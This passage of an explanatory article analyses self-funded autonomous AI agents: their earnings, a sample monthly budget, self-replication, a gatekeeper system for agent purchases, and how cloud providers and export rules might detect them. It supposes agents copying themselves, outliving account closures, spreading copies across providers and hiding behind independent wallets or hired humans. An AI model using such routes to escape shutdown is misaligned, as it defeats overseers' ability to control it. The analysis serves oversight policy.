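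An agent can try again, though, and ten independent attempts at those odds would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance would be lower, because repeated attempts can fail for the same reason. An agent that fails one bank's identity check because it has no passport will fail the next bank's too.

These scores are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the Shanghai AI Laboratory's assessment of 13 models, added a harder test of the later steps. The model must put a complete working copy of itself on another machine, without supervision and under constant threat of termination. Opening accounts may not need such a capable model, since the PurpleUrchin group's software opened thousands of them in 2022.

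### What an agent can earn

Qu and colleagues call self-funded agents a near-term possibility. They collect examples of agents doing each part of the job and argue that somebody could combine the parts, but they report no experiment.

According to a LinkedIn post by a user named Benavides, the user's agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within a week. Other agents already control cryptocurrency wallets. The chatbot Truth Terminal, for example, manages a wallet and a social media account. Most agents of this kind have only one source of income, typically issuing meme coins (joke cryptocurrencies), so a change in one platform's rules could cut off their income.

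Working for clients looked harder. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture and game development. In the 2025 results that Qu and colleagues quote, the best agents succeeded about 2.5% of the time. If each project paid $200, an agent with that success rate would lose money if it spent more than $5 per attempt. Agents have improved since then. At a 25% success rate, an agent could spend up to $50 per attempt, but clients might not tolerate three failures out of four.

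### One agent's monthly budget

Qu and colleagues' break-even test compares an agent's expected income with its operating costs, but they don't put numbers into it. Suppose an agent like Benavides's writes 2,000 posts every week and earns 10 cents from each. A post takes 30,000 tokens, including research and drafts, and failed attempts add a quarter to the cost of model calls. The agent rents a server with 2 vCPUs at 5 cents per vCPU per hour, spends $20 a month on outside tools, and pays a 2% transaction fee on everything it buys. The table shows a 30-day month with each of the two OpenAI models priced earlier.

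| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $857 | $857 |
| Model calls | $720 | $36 |
| Failed attempts | $180 | $9 |
| Server | $72 | $72 |
| Outside tools | $20 | $20 |
| Transaction fees | $20 | $3 |
| Result | Loses $155 | Keeps $717 |

The agent runs out of money with the better model but earns more than it spends with the cheaper one, if the cheaper one's posts earn as much. The income is the least reliable figure, because it comes from one person's account of one week. A website that pays for posts may also stop paying when it finds out that a program is writing them.

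Qu and colleagues mention that MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent running it constantly would spend $720 a month, the same as the table's figure for model calls to GPT-6.1 Sol. It would have $137 left for everything else.

Providers' limits would hardly affect the agent that uses Luna. It spends $45 a month on model calls and rents 2 vCPUs, which is less than Google and AWS allow new paying customers.

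In theory, the agent could also multiply quickly. It clears about $24 a day, so if starting a new copy took $100, it could pay for one about every four days. If every copy did the same, there would be more than 16,000 of them after eight weeks, publishing 33 million posts a week. They would run out of readers long before that. An agent that earns its money from one kind of work probably can't grow much beyond the demand for it, and taking on other kinds requires skills that the blogging agent hasn't shown.

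The agent also earns too little to stop relying on companies that sell model calls. It could avoid them by running a model with downloadable weights on a rented GPU, but at $3 an hour, one GPU costs $2,160 a month, about three times what the agent has left over.

### Sellers that take the money first

Parks's providers lost money because they billed him after use. A seller paid in advance can lose only what the customer uses after the balance runs out. If an agent uses $50 of computing an hour and the seller takes ten minutes to notice that the balance is gone, the seller loses about $8, whether the customer deposited $100 or $10,000.

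Customers can dispute card payments but generally can't reverse cryptocurrency payments, so a seller that accepts cryptocurrency has even less reason to ask who the customer is or to set a credit limit. It might still impose limits on customers to ration scarce GPUs, prevent abuse or comply with the law.

Qu and colleagues expect self-funded agents to rely on cryptocurrency because they have no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account. The paper names two services that accept it for model calls, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. It also mentions x402 and Google's AP2, payment systems that could let a program pay without a person's involvement. It says new cloud services take cryptocurrency too, but doesn't name them.

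It also doesn't give sales figures for any of these companies, and their scale matters. A few small hosts could keep thousands of blogging agents running but probably couldn't supply the GPUs to train a large model.

OpenRouter offers many companies' models through one service. Liu and colleagues cite data showing that open models accounted for about a third of the tokens its customers used in late 2025. Most of the rest presumably went to models that only their developers or approved partners can run. When an agent buys calls to one of these models through OpenRouter, the developer may see OpenRouter as its customer, and the usage tier the developer sets for OpenRouter won't do much to restrain one small agent.

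Services designed for agents with owners have stricter rules. Stripe and Cloudflare, for example, still require a person to accept the terms. A self-funded agent could try to hire someone to do this. RentaHuman, a platform that Qu and colleagues discuss, already lets agents pay people to do physical tasks. Opening an account would be easier, but the person might then be responsible for whatever the agent did with it.

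### Controlling what an agent does with a purchase

A cheap purchase can come with broad permissions, so a budget alone may not limit what an agent can do. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The agent pays the right price, but the machine it receives comes with an administrator's credentials and access to outside networks. The purchase passes every spending check, yet the agent can now do far more than its owner intended.

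Their solution is a gatekeeper program between the agent and its suppliers, which handles each purchase in six steps:

1. The agent proposes a purchase, and the gatekeeper checks that the owner's rules allow it.
2. The gatekeeper reserves the money or other resources needed.
3. It places the order.
4. It puts whatever the provider delivers into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. It works out from the provider's records what the new resource can actually do.
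6. It activates the resource only if those abilities fit the owner's rules.

The agent receives a reference instead of the real credentials. The reference works only through the gatekeeper, which rechecks the rules every time the agent uses the resource.

The rules can cover everything the agent holds from every provider, so the owner can add up the total, which no single provider could do alone. Suppose the owner allows one extra worker program, and the agent signs up for four free ones, each under a different name. A budget would allow all four because they cost nothing, but the gatekeeper would activate only one. If the agent gets a refund for a purchase but keeps a working credential from it, that credential still counts toward the limit.

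In Zhu and Wang's tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. When they connected it to Docker, which runs programs in separate containers, none of 16 unsafe requests led to an unauthorised attempt to start a container. They chose the cases themselves and ran the tests locally, so the results are better evidence that the design works as intended than that it could withstand a determined agent.

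They also prove eight safety properties, assuming that every purchase and every later use goes through the gatekeeper. That assumption would have failed for the DN42 agent, which could order machines from AWS directly. To meet it, an owner would have to give the AWS credentials to the gatekeeper instead of the agent. The provider's records must also be complete enough to show what a resource can do. Zhu and Wang examined 32 items from five existing sources and found that none of them alone supplied everything the gatekeeper needed.

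Quarantine doesn't necessarily stop a provider from charging. A server may start running as soon as the provider creates it, even if the agent can't use it yet. If the DN42 agent's duplicates had gone into quarantine, AWS might still have billed for them until somebody shut them down. The gatekeeper would need to catch that kind of mistake at the first or second step.

AWS already separates some of these decisions by requiring one permission to launch a server and another to give that server a particular set of powers. An owner who withholds the second permission gets part of the benefit without a new system. A self-funded agent has no owner to impose these limits, unless its developer built in the gatekeeper and kept control of it.

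### Can providers keep such an agent small?

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should use compute providers to help enforce rules on advanced AI. Providers already record which machines each customer rents and for how long, because they need this for billing, and they can cut customers off. From the same records they can estimate how much computing a customer could have used:

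computing used = number of chips × peak speed of each × time × share of peak speed achieved

A 2023 US executive order required AI developers to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs running for 90 days at 34% of their peak speed. At $3 per GPU per hour, that would cost about $389 million. Because very few customers spend that much, a provider could investigate each of them thoroughly.

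The blogging agent's 2-vCPU server is far too small to attract this kind of attention. Heim and colleagues also exclude services that sell calls to ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. They kept the scope narrow partly to avoid burdening ordinary customers.

They consider it highly feasible for a provider to cut off an account, but not to cut off a particular AI model, even one spreading like a computer worm. To recognise the model, the provider would have to inspect the customer's code or data, which it normally promises not to do. A provider could therefore cut off a rogue agent's account once somebody had identified it, but might not be able to identify it on its own.

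Data such as power use and network traffic can help providers tell what kind of AI work a customer is running. In one study that Heim and colleagues describe, software using such data distinguished between types of AI work with 95% accuracy. They warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high. If software wrongly flagged 5% of a million honest customers, the provider would have 50,000 of them to investigate. A customer who wanted to hide could also alter the power use and traffic that the software measures.

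Qu and colleagues think control by cloud providers could make self-funded agents rarer but wouldn't eliminate them, because an agent could still spread its copies across providers and countries. They suggest that providers watch for unusual patterns of automated purchases and make fully automated sign-up harder or more expensive.

Both papers could be right, because Heim and colleagues are concerned with very large customers and Qu and colleagues with whether an agent can survive at all. A small agent's survival depends on how long its accounts last:

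shortest useful account life = cost of replacing the account ÷ daily surplus

The agent using GPT-6 Luna makes a profit of $24 a day. If it loses $20 in credit and set-up costs whenever a provider closes an account, each account has to last about 20 hours to pay for its replacement. If it loses $100, the account has to last a little over four days. A provider that kept a $500 deposit when it closed an account for abuse would raise the break-even time to about three weeks. But large deposits would burden honest customers, especially those whose accounts the provider closed by mistake.

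Providers have a better chance of noticing an agent that wants to run a very large model itself. Suppose the model's weights take up 5 terabytes. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the agent would need eight such machines just to hold the weights. At $3 per GPU per hour, the eight machines would cost about $138,000 a month. A provider could reasonably ask a new customer questions before renting out that much hardware. But many ordinary AI companies rent as much, so the size of the order wouldn't be enough to identify the agent.

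### Adding up one buyer's purchases

No provider or regulator appears to keep a running total of the computing one buyer obtains from different sellers. Heim and colleagues think a single provider could add up a customer's use across its own data centres fairly easily. Doing this across several providers is much harder, because each holds only its own records. They compare customers who split work to stay under a reporting threshold to bank customers who split transactions for the same reason, a practice banks call structuring.

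They suggest that providers could exchange information about customers in a form that protects privacy, though this could reveal commercial secrets and raise competition-law problems. Providers could also monitor how fast a customer uses computing, as well as the total. If a customer does half of a training run at one provider and then moves to another, neither provider sees a total above the threshold, but both see the customer using computing at the rate such a run requires.

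A third answer depends on setting the threshold just above what current models need. Each generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a customer training the next one in secret would have to divide the run among about ten providers or more. Few companies can supply that much hardware, and splitting the run would slow it down.

This is a good argument about training, but it doesn't apply to copies of an agent, which can work separately. A thousand copies would run as well spread across 20 providers, with 50 at each, as they would at one.

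President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, after Heim and colleagues wrote. The main new measure is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies from Macau, or from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions on shipping the chips.

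This rule applies when the chips at one data centre, or across "linked" ones, together exceed 12 million on the US government's scale of processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres are networked to share resources and work as a whole. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which would cost about $1.6 million a month to rent at $3 an hour each.

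But the total is for each data centre rather than each buyer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, 2,100 in all, and none of the data centres would reach the threshold if they had no other such customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to check who owns their customers, which would help identify a company buying through subsidiaries. The check doesn't help with a self-funded agent that has a wallet but no company, because the rule depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters.

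In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled hardware through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. If the bill became law, the department could require licences for more kinds of cloud access, but it would still need data from every seller to work out how much computing one buyer had bought in total.

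It would also need to know that the purchases came from the same buyer. Rules requiring providers to verify customers' legal identities, which the department proposed for foreign customers in 2024, could help, but an agent that hired ten people and bought under their names would still look like ten customers.

Payment companies may be better placed to add up an agent's spending across providers. Stripe could total the agent's payments to every provider it pays through Stripe, and OpenRouter could do the same for calls it routes to different companies' models. Many cryptocurrencies record payments publicly, so an investigator who knew the agent's and sellers' wallets could add up the agent's payments to those sellers.

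How easily the investigator could find an agent's copies depends on how the copies handle money. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which copies share a single wallet, or each keeps its own and sends part of its surplus to a wallet shared with the developer. Either would link the copies, and a single wallet would also let the developer cut them all off by withdrawing the money. Qu and colleagues expect developers to prefer these arrangements at first because developers want a share of the profits. Copies with fully independent wallets would be much harder to connect, and nobody could stop them all by emptying one account.
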